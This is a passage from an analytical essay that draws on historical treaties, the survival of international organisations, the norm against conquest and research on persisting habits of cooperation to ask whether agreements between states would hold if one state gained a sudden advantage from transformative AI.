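In 1877 Chief Justice James Prendergast called the Treaty of Waitangi "a simple nullity". The remark was narrower than its reputation suggests, since the passage quoted in *A Simple Nullity?* applies it to the treaty's transfer of sovereignty, which was not directly at issue. But Prendergast also held that courts could not hear claims based on native title, and NZHistory notes that others later used the ruling to justify the loss of much more Māori land. Morris argues in *James Prendergast and the Treaty of Waitangi*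 that critics have largely failed to consider Prendergast as a man of his times. If he was typical of them, a different judge might not have helped Māori much.

Māori kept appealing to the treaty, but courts and parliament generally ignored it until the 1970s, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Waitangi*. After years of protest, parliament passed the Treaty of Waitangi Act in 1975. It set up the Waitangi Tribunal to hear claims that the government had breached the treaty. At first the tribunal could consider only new breaches, but in 1985 parliament let it consider breaches dating back to 1840.

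The tribunal can usually only make recommendations, but its reports have helped produce apologies, the return of some land, and payments worth a small fraction of what Māori lost. In 1987 the Court of Appeal made the government protect Māori claims before it transferred public land to state companies. The court relied on a recent statute that required the government to respect the treaty's principles.

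These gains are not secure. In July 2026 the tribunal urged the government to pause its changes to treaty clauses in legislation (Tukaki, 2026, *Waitangi Tribunal Calls for Immediate Halt to Treaty Clause Reforms*). The following week David Seymour, who leads the ACT party, said that governments increasingly ignored the tribunal (Tukaki, 2026, *The Tribunal Is Being Ignored*). ACT has since announced a plan to abolish it, according to the Otago Daily Times headline *ACT reveals plan to end Waitangi Tribunal*.

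The Treaty of Waitangi gives some reason to think that cooperative norms can persist. The balance of force never shifted back towards Māori, yet the treaty regained influence because it gave them a text to appeal to and many other New Zealanders came to think the government should honour it. But Māori waited about a century, and they won as citizens and voters of the state that had taken their land. A similar recovery would come too late to keep B independent.

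### China and the Opium Wars

China and Britain had no treaty as equals before Britain's industrial power overturned the diplomatic customs that China had designed. Under those customs, rulers in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere sent envoys to bow to the Chinese emperor and present tribute, and received gifts, recognition and trade in return. From 1757, European merchants could trade by sea only at Guangzhou, through licensed Chinese firms. Britain asked for an embassy and more ports in 1793 and accepted the emperor's refusal.

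By 1840 Britain had steam-powered gunboats that could fight their way up Chinese rivers. It went to war after Chinese officials destroyed more than 1,000 tonnes of opium belonging to British traders. The Treaty of Nanjing (1842) gave Britain Hong Kong, opened five ports and ended the monopoly that licensed Chinese merchants held on foreign trade. After a second war, from 1856 to 1860, China had to accept foreign ambassadors in Beijing under new treaties. Historians call these agreements the unequal treaties because China gave up rights that the other side kept, including the right to try foreigners in its own courts and to set its own tariffs.

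The winners nevertheless kept parts of the old order. The Qing dynasty stayed in power, and Britain and France helped it defeat a huge rebellion because they wanted a government that could keep the ports open and pay what it owed. Even the foreigners' legal privileges had a precedent. The historian Joseph Fletcher pointed out that in 1835 China had let Kokand, a Central Asian state, supervise its own merchants in the far west of the empire. Korea continued to send tribute missions to China until the 1890s.

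The new rules sometimes protected China too. In 1864 a Prussian warship seized Danish merchant ships in Chinese waters. Chinese officials protested, using arguments from an American textbook on international law that a missionary was translating for them, and Prussia released the ships. Prussia gave up very little by complying, so the case is weak evidence that the rules could restrain a stronger country.

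Rivalry among the foreign powers helped China less than it might have. Their treaties contained most-favoured-nation clauses, so a privilege won by one power went to the others as well. States that distrusted each other could therefore share what any of them took from China. Britain and the United States gave up their legal privileges there only in 1943, when they needed China as an ally against Japan. If several states acquire advanced AI at about the same time, B can't assume that their rivalry will protect it.

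### Strong states that held back

These cases may make strong states look worse than they are, because a broken treaty attracts more attention than one that is kept. In 1817 the United States and Britain agreed to keep only a few small warships on the Great Lakes, between the United States and what is now Canada. The United States now has about eight times Canada's population and far stronger armed forces, but the agreement is still in force and the two countries have not fought each other since.

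Fear of war with Britain explains why the United States left Canada alone in the early decades. It explains much less after about 1900, when Britain had little prospect of defending Canada. By then Americans could buy what they wanted from Canada, and conquest would have added little. Siam, now Thailand, is a clearer case of a weaker state protected by rivalry between stronger ones. In 1896 Britain and France promised each other not to send troops into central Siam, which separated their colonies. Siam stayed independent, but both powers took territory from its edges.

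The prospect of heavy losses probably did more to save Finland. The Soviet Union had more than forty times Finland's population when it attacked in 1939, and it lost over 100,000 soldiers in less than four months. Stalin took about a tenth of Finland's territory but did not occupy the country, either then or after their second war ended in 1944. For decades afterwards, Finland also had to be careful not to offend Moscow.

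Beliefs seem to matter most when conquest is easy. Richard Maass argues in *The Picky Eagle* (2020) that the United States stopped annexing its neighbours largely because politicians did not want to give large non-white populations a share in American democracy. In 1870, for example, the Senate rejected President Grant's treaty to annex the Dominican Republic. This prejudice restrained annexation, but it did not protect people whose land Americans could take without making them voters.

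Beliefs also influenced the Indian Removal Act of 1830, which authorised the president to exchange tribes' land in the east for land west of the Mississippi. The bill passed narrowly. Jenkins and Gray (2023), in *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act*, found that ideology was the main factor in how House members voted. Every member faced the same balance of power, so that balance alone cannot explain why they voted differently, although a politician's ideology may partly reflect what local voters wanted.

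Panama is the best evidence that a stronger country sometimes chooses restraint. In 1977 the United States agreed to hand over the Panama Canal, which it could easily have kept by force. The Senate approved the handover with one vote to spare. American troops invaded Panama in 1989 to remove its ruler, but the United States still gave up the canal on schedule ten years later. The decision was partly self-interested, because President Carter had worried about sabotage and about relations with the rest of Latin America.

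Domestic law did little to stop the stronger side at the time. It mattered mainly later, when courts and tribunals let the losers claim something back. That required the stronger state to keep independent courts and to let the people it had dispossessed use them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Three features of these cases could easily recur. The stronger side demanded more in each new agreement, its citizens pushed ahead of its government, and officials looked for legal cover even when they had the power to act without it. If A followed this pattern, it might let its companies exploit the province's minerals and then ask B to sign a revised treaty that recognises the result. It would probably not denounce its existing treaty with B.

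Transformative AI could shift power much faster. The settler population of the United States doubled about every 25 years between 1780 and 1870, which left time for hundreds of treaties. The weaker side could give ground gradually, though it often ended up with very little, much as B did in the slow version of Fearon's model. If A pulls ahead in five years, B may get only one or two chances to renegotiate. The Sioux waited 103 years for their court award, and A's courts would have little time to act.

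A and B start with a legal advantage over earlier treaty partners because they accept the same law of treaties and recognise each other as equals. Prendergast, by contrast, could dismiss Māori as savages incapable of signing a treaty. But shared law only helps if the stronger side is willing to follow it, and the United States called its treaties with tribes the law of the land while breaking them. If AI systems held power themselves, B could not even count on a shared legal tradition. Whether such systems would respect human property is a separate question.

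Nuclear weapons are another difference. None of the weaker parties above could destroy the stronger side's cities. The comparison is therefore probably too pessimistic for states that can do this, provided Fearon is right that AI will not remove that threat.

The weaker side's economic value could protect or endanger it. China kept its government partly because foreigners wanted to trade with it. The Sioux had land that Americans wanted, but few Americans needed the Sioux themselves. Today B is closer to China's position, since A's firms buy what B's people make. If AI can do that work more cheaply while AI data centres need B's minerals and electricity, B's position becomes more like that of the Sioux after 1874. A state with little that A wants might be left alone, as most of the Michigan communities were.

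## How long do international organisations and norms last, and what ends them?

Historians have written a great deal about the Black Hills and Waitangi because so much went wrong there. Most international arrangements get far less attention, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often they last. Political scientists have tried to get a better estimate by counting how many survive.

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist, including any that had done nothing for ten years but still existed on paper. The data exclude treaties between two states, like the one between A and B, so they are only an indirect guide to such a treaty's chances of survival.

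Successors replaced 61 of the defunct organisations, and another 40 merged with other bodies or joined them, so some of the work of these 101 probably continued elsewhere. Members formally dissolved 58, while another 48 fell into disuse. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired. About 21 per cent of all the organisations ended without a successor or merger.

The organisations that died had lasted 23 years on average, and half of them died within twenty years of founding. These figures leave out the organisations that survived, so they understate how long organisations tend to last. If ten organisations start in 1900, two close in 1920 and eight are still running, the average age at death is 20, although most of them have lasted more than a century. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

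### Deaths cluster in upheavals

In a follow-up, *What kills international organisations?* (2020), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compared periods when the balance of power was changing quickly with calmer ones. She also counted the Great Depression and decolonisation as shocks.

| Period | Conditions | Share of organisations that died, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1913 | Calm | 3% |
| 1914–1923 | First World War and aftermath | 35% |
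| 1924–1928 | Calm | 0% |
| 1929–1938 | Great Depression | 22% |
| 1939–1949 | Second World War and aftermath | 27% |
| 1950–1955 | Calm | 19% |
| 1956–1967 | Decolonisation | 19% |
| 1968–1978 | Calm | 8% |
| 1979–1988 | Calm | 6% |
| 1989–1998 | End of the Cold War | 18% |
| 1999–2016 | Calm | 6% |

The pattern is clear except in the early 1950s. The type of organisation also mattered. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, the First World War and its aftermath ended 16, including both security bodies but only two of the 19 technical ones. The Universal Postal Union and the forerunner of today's International Telecommunication Union survived both world wars. States at war still want their letters delivered, and replacing a technical standard that everyone uses is expensive.

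Among organisations less than ten years old, 55 per cent died between 1939 and 1949, about twice the average rate. Small membership also went with a higher risk of death across the two centuries. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to found a body to control military AI shortly before transformative AI arrives, because the body would be young, would deal with security, and might have few members.

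Two river commissions show how a shift in power can end an organisation. The European Commission of the Danube kept the river open to shipping from 1856. It could collect tolls and borrow money, which helped it survive a near-bankruptcy in 1866. In 1936 Germany renounced cooperation with the commissions that governed its rivers, and in 1940 it declared the Danube commission dissolved. The Soviet Union controlled most of the river after the war and refused to restore the old system of free navigation. The Rhine's commission had similar origins and still exists, largely because the Western Allies controlled that river, which mattered more than the two commissions' rules.

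### Staff, size and organisations that barely function

An organisation can also survive while achieving little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. Gray classed an active organisation as alive if its members traded at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. If they traded less, it was a "zombie". About 90 per cent of the organisations formally survived, but this included the 38 per cent that were zombies as well as the 52 per cent that were alive.

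The test is crude, because members may trade more or less than predicted for reasons unrelated to the organisation. It also misses useful work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little to liberalise trade but became an important peacekeeping body.

Idle organisations can revive, too. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026) describes the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States created in 1948 to help administer Marshall Plan aid. By the late 1950s the aid had ended and the organisation produced little of importance, but its members kept meeting. In 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which took on economic statistics and reviews of national policy. If they had closed it in 1958, they would have lost the forum in which they negotiated the change.

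Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 international organisations and found that staff size mattered most for survival. Their estimates for the years after 1945 imply that an organisation with more than 50 employees faced about a tenth of the risk of dying that an otherwise similar smaller one did. Officials can help their organisation survive by looking for new tasks, brokering compromises and lobbying for money. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency's staff persuaded other governments to pay more.

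Clauses that made a treaty flexible, such as rights to withdraw or amend, had no significant effect on survival. This is surprising because negotiators include them partly to help agreements cope with shocks.

The finding about staff may partly reflect the commitment of member states, which are likely to hire more people for bodies they value. Records are also sparse for organisations that ended long ago. Debre and Dijkstra coded a body as small when they found some description of it but no sign of a sizeable staff, which could make small bodies look more fragile than they were.

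Only four large organisations in the sample ended, three of them after enormous upheavals: the League of Nations, the commission that oversaw the Allied occupation of the Rhineland, and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. A large secretariat seems to protect an organisation well against budget cuts and hostile governments, but these three cases suggest that it protects less well against the collapse of the order that created the organisation.

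### From the League to the United Nations

Debre and Dijkstra count the League of Nations as an organisation that died, whereas Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats it as a case of succession. Both descriptions are reasonable, because some of its parts ended and others continued.

The League's promise of collective security had lost most of its effect by the late 1930s, after members failed to stop Japan in Manchuria or Italy in Ethiopia, but the League's technical work continued. In February 1946 the UN General Assembly's *Transfer of Certain Functions, Activities and Assets of the League of Nations* provided for the United Nations to take over powers that existing treaties had given to the League. The General Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to keep the League's library running, complete its published series of treaties and hire some of its experienced staff to continue work that included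 statistics, the monitoring of epidemics and the control of opium.

The assemblies of the League of Nations and the United Nations both approved a "Common Plan" for the handover, according to a history by Aarhus University. UN Geneva reports that 35 of the League's 46 members met in April 1946 to dissolve it, and that its secretariat had only twenty officials left by early 1947. The United Nations officially has no connection with the League, but UN Geneva's *The founding of the United Nations* notes that the UN took over the League's headquarters.

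The founders changed the security rules much more. Almost any member of the League's Council could block a decision, while in the UN Security Council only five of the war's victors can. Inheritance therefore worked well for subjects on which the winners had no reason to start again. If A emerges from the AI transition as the dominant power, it might be willing to keep the old rules on epidemics and airline safety, but B's border would depend on what A wanted in the new security rules.

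### NATO without the Soviet Union

NATO lost its main purpose in 1991 without suffering a defeat. Many scholars, including Mearsheimer, doubted that it would last, but it has since grown from 16 members to 32.

Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, agrees with Keohane that institutions last partly because they are easier to maintain than to create. But she thinks their survival also depends on whether their rules and procedures are specific assets, useful for one task, or general assets, useful for several. A plan to stop Soviet tanks in a German valley is a specific asset. A joint command and a habit of sharing defence plans are general assets, because they also help members run a peacekeeping force or avoid suspicion among themselves. NATO had general assets and used them in Bosnia in the 1990s. The Warsaw Pact, its Soviet-led counterpart, had been mainly a means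 of Soviet control, and its members dissolved it in 1991.

There are simpler explanations for NATO's survival. The United States still wanted the alliance and had the means to lead it, and many of the states that joined later did so because they still feared Russia. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also looked for signs of adaptability in a wider group of organisations, and found that neither a broad remit nor strong central powers significantly reduced deaths in the periods studied. Wallander's account is plausible for NATO but has not been shown to hold for international organisations in general.

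NATO's survival is also weak evidence that an institution can restrain a powerful member. The alliance did not ask the United States to give up anything it badly wanted. When several members opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States went ahead without NATO.

### Leaving a treaty lawfully

States can often leave a treaty instead of breaking it. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements. Those bodies and agreements may survive, because the effects of withdrawal vary. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's end, but the departure of a region's dominant state can prompt reform instead.

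Arms control treaties usually allow a party to leave if extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party judges for itself whether this has happened and has to give notice, typically three or six months. A leap in AI could easily qualify. If the treaty with B had such a clause, A could announce that AI had changed its security needs, wait out the notice period and leave without breaking the treaty.

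If its treaty with state B has no exit clause, state A might turn to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on fundamental change of circumstances. A would have to show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent to the treaty, and that the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. These tests are hard to pass, and A cannot use the Article at all if the treaty establishes a boundary or if the change results from A's own breach. Otherwise, A would normally have to notify B and wait three months, and B could object.

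The International Court of Justice has rejected arguments that changed circumstances release a state from a treaty, which are quite close to one a state might make about AI. In the early 1970s Iceland wanted to escape a 1961 agreement that let Britain take disputes over fishing limits to the Court. Iceland argued that modern fishing methods had changed the situation. The Court replied in 1973 that new fishing methods had not transformed Iceland's promise to let judges settle such disputes. In 1997 the Court rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams. Hungary had pointed to the fall of communism, the project's poor economics and new environmental knowledge. The judges thought such knowledge was foreseeable, and noted that the treaty already allowed for adjustments.

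But the plea can succeed. In 1998 the European Court of Justice accepted that war and the break-up of Yugoslavia had justified the European Community in suspending trade concessions.

A state could most persuasively argue that AI was a fundamental change if it transformed what the state had to do. Suppose states A and B agree to open every data centre above a certain computing power to inspectors. Fifty sites qualify at first, but fifteen years later computers have improved so much that half a million office buildings qualify. A could fairly say that it never promised inspections on this scale, though B would answer that everybody knew computers were improving. If A had instead promised not to invade B, what it had to do would be unchanged.

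### The end of the nuclear treaties

No nuclear power has relied on Article 62 to leave a major arms control treaty. The treaties ended in other ways, and the first important exit followed a large shift in power.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, when they were rough military equals. By 2001 the Soviet Union had been gone for ten years and the American economy was more than thirty times the size of Russia's. President George W. Bush wanted to change the treaty to allow defences against states such as North Korea, but Russia would not agree. He gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended in June 2002. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

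This is close to the case of A and B, because the side that had become stronger left lawfully when the treaty restricted what it wanted to do. It is less alarming because the treaty outlasted the Soviet Union by a decade and Russia could still destroy American cities. Leaving also had consequences for the United States. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

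Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. It was also worried about China, which had never joined and had built many missiles of this kind. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles first, but gave up that promise in August 2025.

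New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and refused inspections, but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and President Trump called for a new one instead of an extension. As of late 2026, no treaty limits how many nuclear weapons the two countries may deploy.

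Countries can keep to arms limits even after they expire. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range weapons, yet the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to its limits until 1986. The United States and Russia could again keep to expired limits because neither wants to pay for an arms race. Without inspections, though, each has to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's forces, and both have stored warheads they could load onto existing missiles.

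The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which commits most states not to acquire nuclear weapons, has lasted better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s. Nine have them now, although American protection of allies probably explains part of the difference. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, in 2003. Unlike the treaties that ended, which limited the strongest states, this one places most of its limits on weaker states.

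### The norm against conquest

B depends even more on the rule that states may not take one another's land by force. The rule is in the UN Charter and seemed to work for most of the period since 1945. Mark Zacher's *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) found that about 80 per cent of territorial wars in the three centuries before 1945 led to a transfer of land, compared with about 30 per cent from 1946 to 2000. Zacher counted no major successful seizure of land after Morocco took most of Western Sahara in 1976. Western democracies had promoted the norm after the world wars, and many newly independent states supported it because their own borders were open to challenge.

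In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro trace the decline of conquest to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which outlawed war. They argue that before the pact, a victor could lawfully keep what it had conquered. Afterwards, other states could refuse to recognise the conqueror's title, as the United States did when Japan took Manchuria. After 1945, the Allies reversed many of the conquests made since the pact. By Hathaway and Shapiro's count, the average state's chance of suffering a conquest in any year fell from 1.33 per cent between 1816 and 1928 (about once in 75 years) to 0.17 per cent after 1948 (about once in 590 years).

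The drop is large, but it came two decades after the pact and just after nuclear weapons and American dominance arrived. Trade had also made land less important as a source of wealth, and nationalism had made occupied people harder to rule. Hathaway and Shapiro can reply that a new legal rule needs time and institutions before it works. Still, the timing makes it hard to say how much of the drop the rule explains. AI could also weaken several of the other causes. For example, machines that watch and police an occupied city would make it easier to hold.

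Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) found that attempts to conquer whole countries became rare, but states kept seizing small areas, often thinly populated or undefended, and betting that the victim would not start a war over them. China did this at Mischief Reef in the South China Sea in 1995, and Pakistani troops did it on the heights near Kargil in 1999. On this evidence, the norm against conquest protects a country's existence much better than its border territory.

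Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a far larger violation. Russia had taken Crimea in 2014, and in September 2022 it declared four more regions part of Russia, though it fully controlled at most one of them, Luhansk. The UN General Assembly condemned the annexations by 143 votes to 5, and almost no government has recognised them. Russia held referendums under occupation instead of defending conquest as such, and, as Chesterman notes, it borrowed arguments that some Western lawyers had used to excuse NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo.

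Support for the rule then weakened in the United States, which had done most to uphold it. In February 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution backing Ukraine's territorial integrity, which passed by 93 votes to 18 with 65 abstentions. A draft American peace plan in November would have recognised Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian in practice. President Trump also demanded Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and for a year declined to rule out force. He ruled it out in January 2026 after European governments resisted. Earlier that month American troops had seized Venezuela's president, which many lawyers considered an illegal use of force, although the United States annexed no territory.

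There have been too few conquests to show whether the norm against conquest is eroding. At Hathaway and Shapiro's post-war rate, a world of about 195 states would see one conquest every three years on average, so two in five years would be unremarkable. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, but most were within countries, so they are weak evidence about conquest.

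What powerful governments say and accept is more informative, and by that measure the norm does seem to be weakening. Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, has annexed large parts of Ukraine, and the United States, another permanent member, has offered to accept much of the result. Most states still reject conquest, and Russia has lost many lives and spent heavily to take this land. But B should worry that the states closest to A's position are taking the rule less seriously, and that this began before any of them had transformative AI. If Russia keeps the land and its trade recovers, A's leaders will have a recent example of a large conquest that succeeded.

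### From ordinary decades to an extreme shock

If the recent death rate of 6 per cent a decade continues, an organisation has an 88 per cent chance of lasting another twenty years. At the rate for 1914 to 1923, the chance is 42 per cent. A forecaster who expects transformative AI within those twenty years should at least start from the lower number.

Even that may be too optimistic. Suppose that each of 100 organisations has a breaking point, and that the worst shock so far measured 40 on some scale and destroyed 40 of them. The other 60 must have breaking points above 40. If those are spread evenly between 40 and 100, a shock of 90 would destroy 50 of the 60. But the same historical record is also consistent with all 60 having breaking points above 90, in which case the shock would destroy none of them.

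The past shocks also differ in kind from the one that would threaten B most, which is a single state gaining a decisive strategic advantage. After both world wars, several strong states remained, and they rebuilt institutions because they expected to have to deal with one another. A state with a decisive advantage would have no such need. But if AI spreads quickly among several powers, the world wars may be too pessimistic a guide, since they ended organisations partly by cutting off travel and money and turning members into enemies. A fast but peaceful change in power might do less damage than we would expect from the figures for 1914 to 1923.

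## Do habits of cooperation outlive the incentives that formed them?

If power shifts quickly but peacefully, most of A's diplomats and officers will keep their jobs. They learned how to deal with B when the two states were about equal and neither gained by cheating. They might keep cooperating out of habit even after it stops serving A's interests. Researchers have looked for such habits in laboratories, where they can change the rewards and watch what people do, and in places whose rulers or borders changed long ago.

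### Twenty minutes of practice

*Habits of Virtue*, by Peysakhovich and Rand, describes a 2012 experiment with 96 people at Harvard. Participants first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners for small sums of money. In some sessions, the rules favoured cooperation. Each partner earned 4 units per round if both cooperated and 1 if both cheated, while a lone cheater earned 5. Each pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another round. In the other sessions, a lone cheater earned 6 and the chance of another round was 1 in 8.

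If we treat the chance of another round as the discount factor, the formula used earlier for A's treaty gives a threshold of 0.25 under the first rules and 0.4 under the second. Cooperation was therefore sustainable in the first sessions but not in the second, and the players soon behaved accordingly.

After about 50 rounds, which took less than 20 minutes, everyone made a set of one-off decisions about anonymous partners. In one, a player received 100 units and could give any amount to someone who had no say. People from the cooperative sessions gave 22.7 per cent on average, and people from the other sessions gave 9.5 per cent. When players decided how much to return to a partner who had trusted them with money, the figures were 33.7 and 22.1 per cent.

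In a second experiment, with 122 people, those from the cooperative sessions spent more of their own money to punish players who had been selfish towards someone else. This could help B, because officials in other countries with the same habit might support sanctions against A that were expensive for their own side. But in a game where selfishness also hurt the punisher, the earlier practice made no significant difference to how much people punished.

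Peysakhovich and Rand's first experiment had only six sessions, each assigned as a whole to one set of rules or the other, so its result could be due to chance. If the practice had no effect, the three cooperative sessions would still be the three most generous one time in 20. An online version with 237 Americans gave a similar result (27.4 against 16.5 per cent), which makes chance a less likely explanation. But neither version included people who had not practised at all, so the difference may have come from cooperation making people kinder or from cheating making them meaner. Peysakhovich and Rand also cite a 2004 study by Bohnet and Huck in which earlier repeated play made no difference to how much people trusted each other in a one-off game.

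The one-off decisions also came straight after the practice, and players did not learn the result of one before making the next, so they could not discover that generosity no longer benefited them. In two other experiments that Peysakhovich and Rand discuss, by Duffy and Ochs (2009) and Fréchette and Yuksel (2013), people first played under rules that could sustain cooperation and then under rules that could not. Cooperation fell sharply when the rules changed. It was a little higher in the first decision under the new rules than in later ones, but soon sank to a very low level.

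So the habit was real but lasted only a few rounds once people could see what they lost by it. Rounds are hard to convert into years. If A's officials learn mainly from border crises, and a crisis happens every two years, a few rounds might take most of a decade. But they could learn much faster if their advisers work out what A would gain by cheating.

### Precedents that people still need

Habits last much longer in games where cooperating is worthwhile only for people who expect everyone else to cooperate too. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Brandts and Cooper put people into groups of four and told them they worked for the same firm. Each person chose how hard to work, effort cost money, and everyone's bonus depended on the lowest effort in the group. With a small bonus, most groups sank to low effort. A larger bonus got many of them to work harder, and when Brandts and Cooper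 later reduced it, groups that had reached a high level mostly stayed there.

The results differ because of what each person gains by abandoning the habit. After the rules changed in the prisoner's dilemmas, a player could gain by defecting while the others cooperated, so cooperation could no longer sustain itself. After the bonus fell in the imaginary firm, a worker still gained nothing by slacking off while the others worked hard, so the precedent of high effort lasted.

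A would probably keep sharing radio frequencies with B and following the same rules for passing ships at sea, since it gains nothing from interference or collisions. Its promise to leave the border province alone is more like a prisoner's dilemma once the province is easy to take, because A could gain by breaking it.

### What newcomers pick up

Officials also retire, and their successors never worked under the old conditions. Jacobs and Campbell studied this kind of turnover in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition* (1961), using an optical illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who judged the light alone thought it moved just under 4 inches. Newcomers placed in small groups with accomplices who claimed to see it move 15 or 16 inches gave exaggerated estimates too.

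After each block of judgements, the experimenters replaced one member of the group, starting with the accomplices. The exaggeration continued after the last accomplice had left, because people who had picked it up passed it on to the next arrivals. But each newcomer also relied on what they saw for themselves, so the estimates moved back towards normal, and the tradition had more or less disappeared after about four or five further replacements.

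The belief lasted a fairly long time for one with no basis, but nobody in the group had a reason to want a different answer. By contrast, a newcomer to A's defence ministry would hear from colleagues that A respects the border, but would also see that A could profit by crossing it.

### Attitudes that lasted for generations

Outside the laboratory, some attitudes seem to have survived for a century or more. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nunn and Wantchekon combined records of slave exports with survey answers from more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries. People whose ethnic groups had lost more members to the slave trade trusted their relatives, neighbours and local councils less. A one-standard-deviation increase in slave exports was associated with trust that was very roughly 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations lower. The difference is modest, but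 it is remarkable that it remained after more than a hundred years.

If the slave trade also damaged local government, that damage might explain this mistrust. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore compared people by where they lived as well as by ancestry. Ancestry accounted for most of the effect, which suggests that parents passed mistrust on to their children. Mistrust was once a sensible defence, because those who captured slaves often tricked or kidnapped people they knew.

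A second study, *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!* (2016), by Becker, Boeckh, Hainz and Woessmann, is closer to the case of officials. The Habsburg Empire, which collapsed in 1918, had a relatively well-respected civil service. Its old border now runs through several countries in eastern Europe, so people on both sides within each country have shared national laws for about a century. Becker and colleagues compared communities close to the old border and found that people on the Habsburg side trusted courts and police more and paid them fewer bribes.

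None of the original civil servants were still alive, and most of these places had been through decades of communism. The habit may have survived because it resembles the imaginary firm more than the prisoner's dilemma. A clerk who expects citizens to complain about bribes is less likely to ask for one, and citizens who rarely meet a corrupt clerk are more likely to complain.

*Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) uses surveys from 1997 and 2002 to compare East and West Germans, who had lived under different systems for about 45 years and then under the same one. East Germans were much more likely to think that the state should provide for people's financial security. The gap was shrinking, and at that rate it would take 20 to 40 years to close. About a third of the change came from older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest came from people changing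 their minds.

That result matters for A because it suggests that habits don't end mainly because the people who hold them are replaced. It also gives the most useful figure for timing, since a habit that takes 20 to 40 years to fade could easily outlast a five-year transition to advanced AI. However, East Germans lost almost nothing by keeping their old opinion about the welfare state, whereas A's ministers would give up a province every year they kept their habit.

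In the African study, the habit that lasted was mistrust, and it began with betrayal. If A breaks its treaty, people in B and in the countries watching might likewise remain suspicious of A's promises long after A has reason to want their trust again.

### Tradition where the climate changed

Other groups have abandoned their customs quickly. The English Puritans who settled Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century soon took up large-scale slavery and privateering. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) gives this example and tests one explanation of why customs last longer in some societies than in others. The explanation is that tradition is more useful where each generation faces much the same conditions as the last.

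Their model has two possible actions, one of which is right for current conditions. The right action pays β and the wrong one costs β. Some people pay κ to find out which is right, while traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation for free. In each generation there is a probability Δ of a shock, after which either action is equally likely to be the right one. The shares of the two groups settle where both do equally well, and the share of traditionalists is then

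x = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ)),

or zero if Δ is larger than κ/β. Suppose finding out costs half of what the right action pays. If a shock happens in one generation out of ten, 89 per cent of people are traditionalists. If it happens in three out of ten, 57 per cent are, and if it happens in half of all generations, nobody is.

The share of traditionalists determines how long an outdated custom survives. If everyone follows the old custom and a single shock makes it the wrong one, 55 per cent of people in the first society would still follow it after five generations, compared with 6 per cent in the second.

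To measure Δ, Giuliano and Nunn used evidence such as tree rings and ice cores to estimate how much average temperature varied between seventy 20-year generations, from the year 500 to 1900. They matched these estimates to the places where people's ancestors had lived. In surveys across 74 countries, populations whose ancestors' climate was one standard deviation less stable rated tradition 0.36 standard deviations less important. Between ethnic groups in the same country, the difference was only 0.05 standard deviations.

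They also looked at how well the share of women in paid work in 1970 predicted the share in 2012. In the country whose ancestors had the most stable climate, each additional percentage point in 1970 was associated with an additional 0.66 of a point in 2012, but the two shares had no detectable relationship in the country whose ancestors had the least stable climate.

If the theory is right, A's foreign ministry, after decades of calm with B, would tend to promote people who follow precedent and who would be slow to reconsider the treaty when A becomes stronger. That could protect B for a while. But if AI keeps changing conditions every few years, following precedent would serve A badly in many other areas too, and the ministry would start to favour people who work out each policy afresh. The climate evidence can't show how quickly this would happen, because it concerns differences that built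 up over fourteen centuries.

### When neighbouring places resemble each other

Much of this research faces a serious statistical objection. Neighbouring places tend to be alike in income, religion, climate and many other ways, so 200 towns may provide far fewer than 200 independent observations. If researchers ignore this, two unrelated variables can appear strongly correlated.

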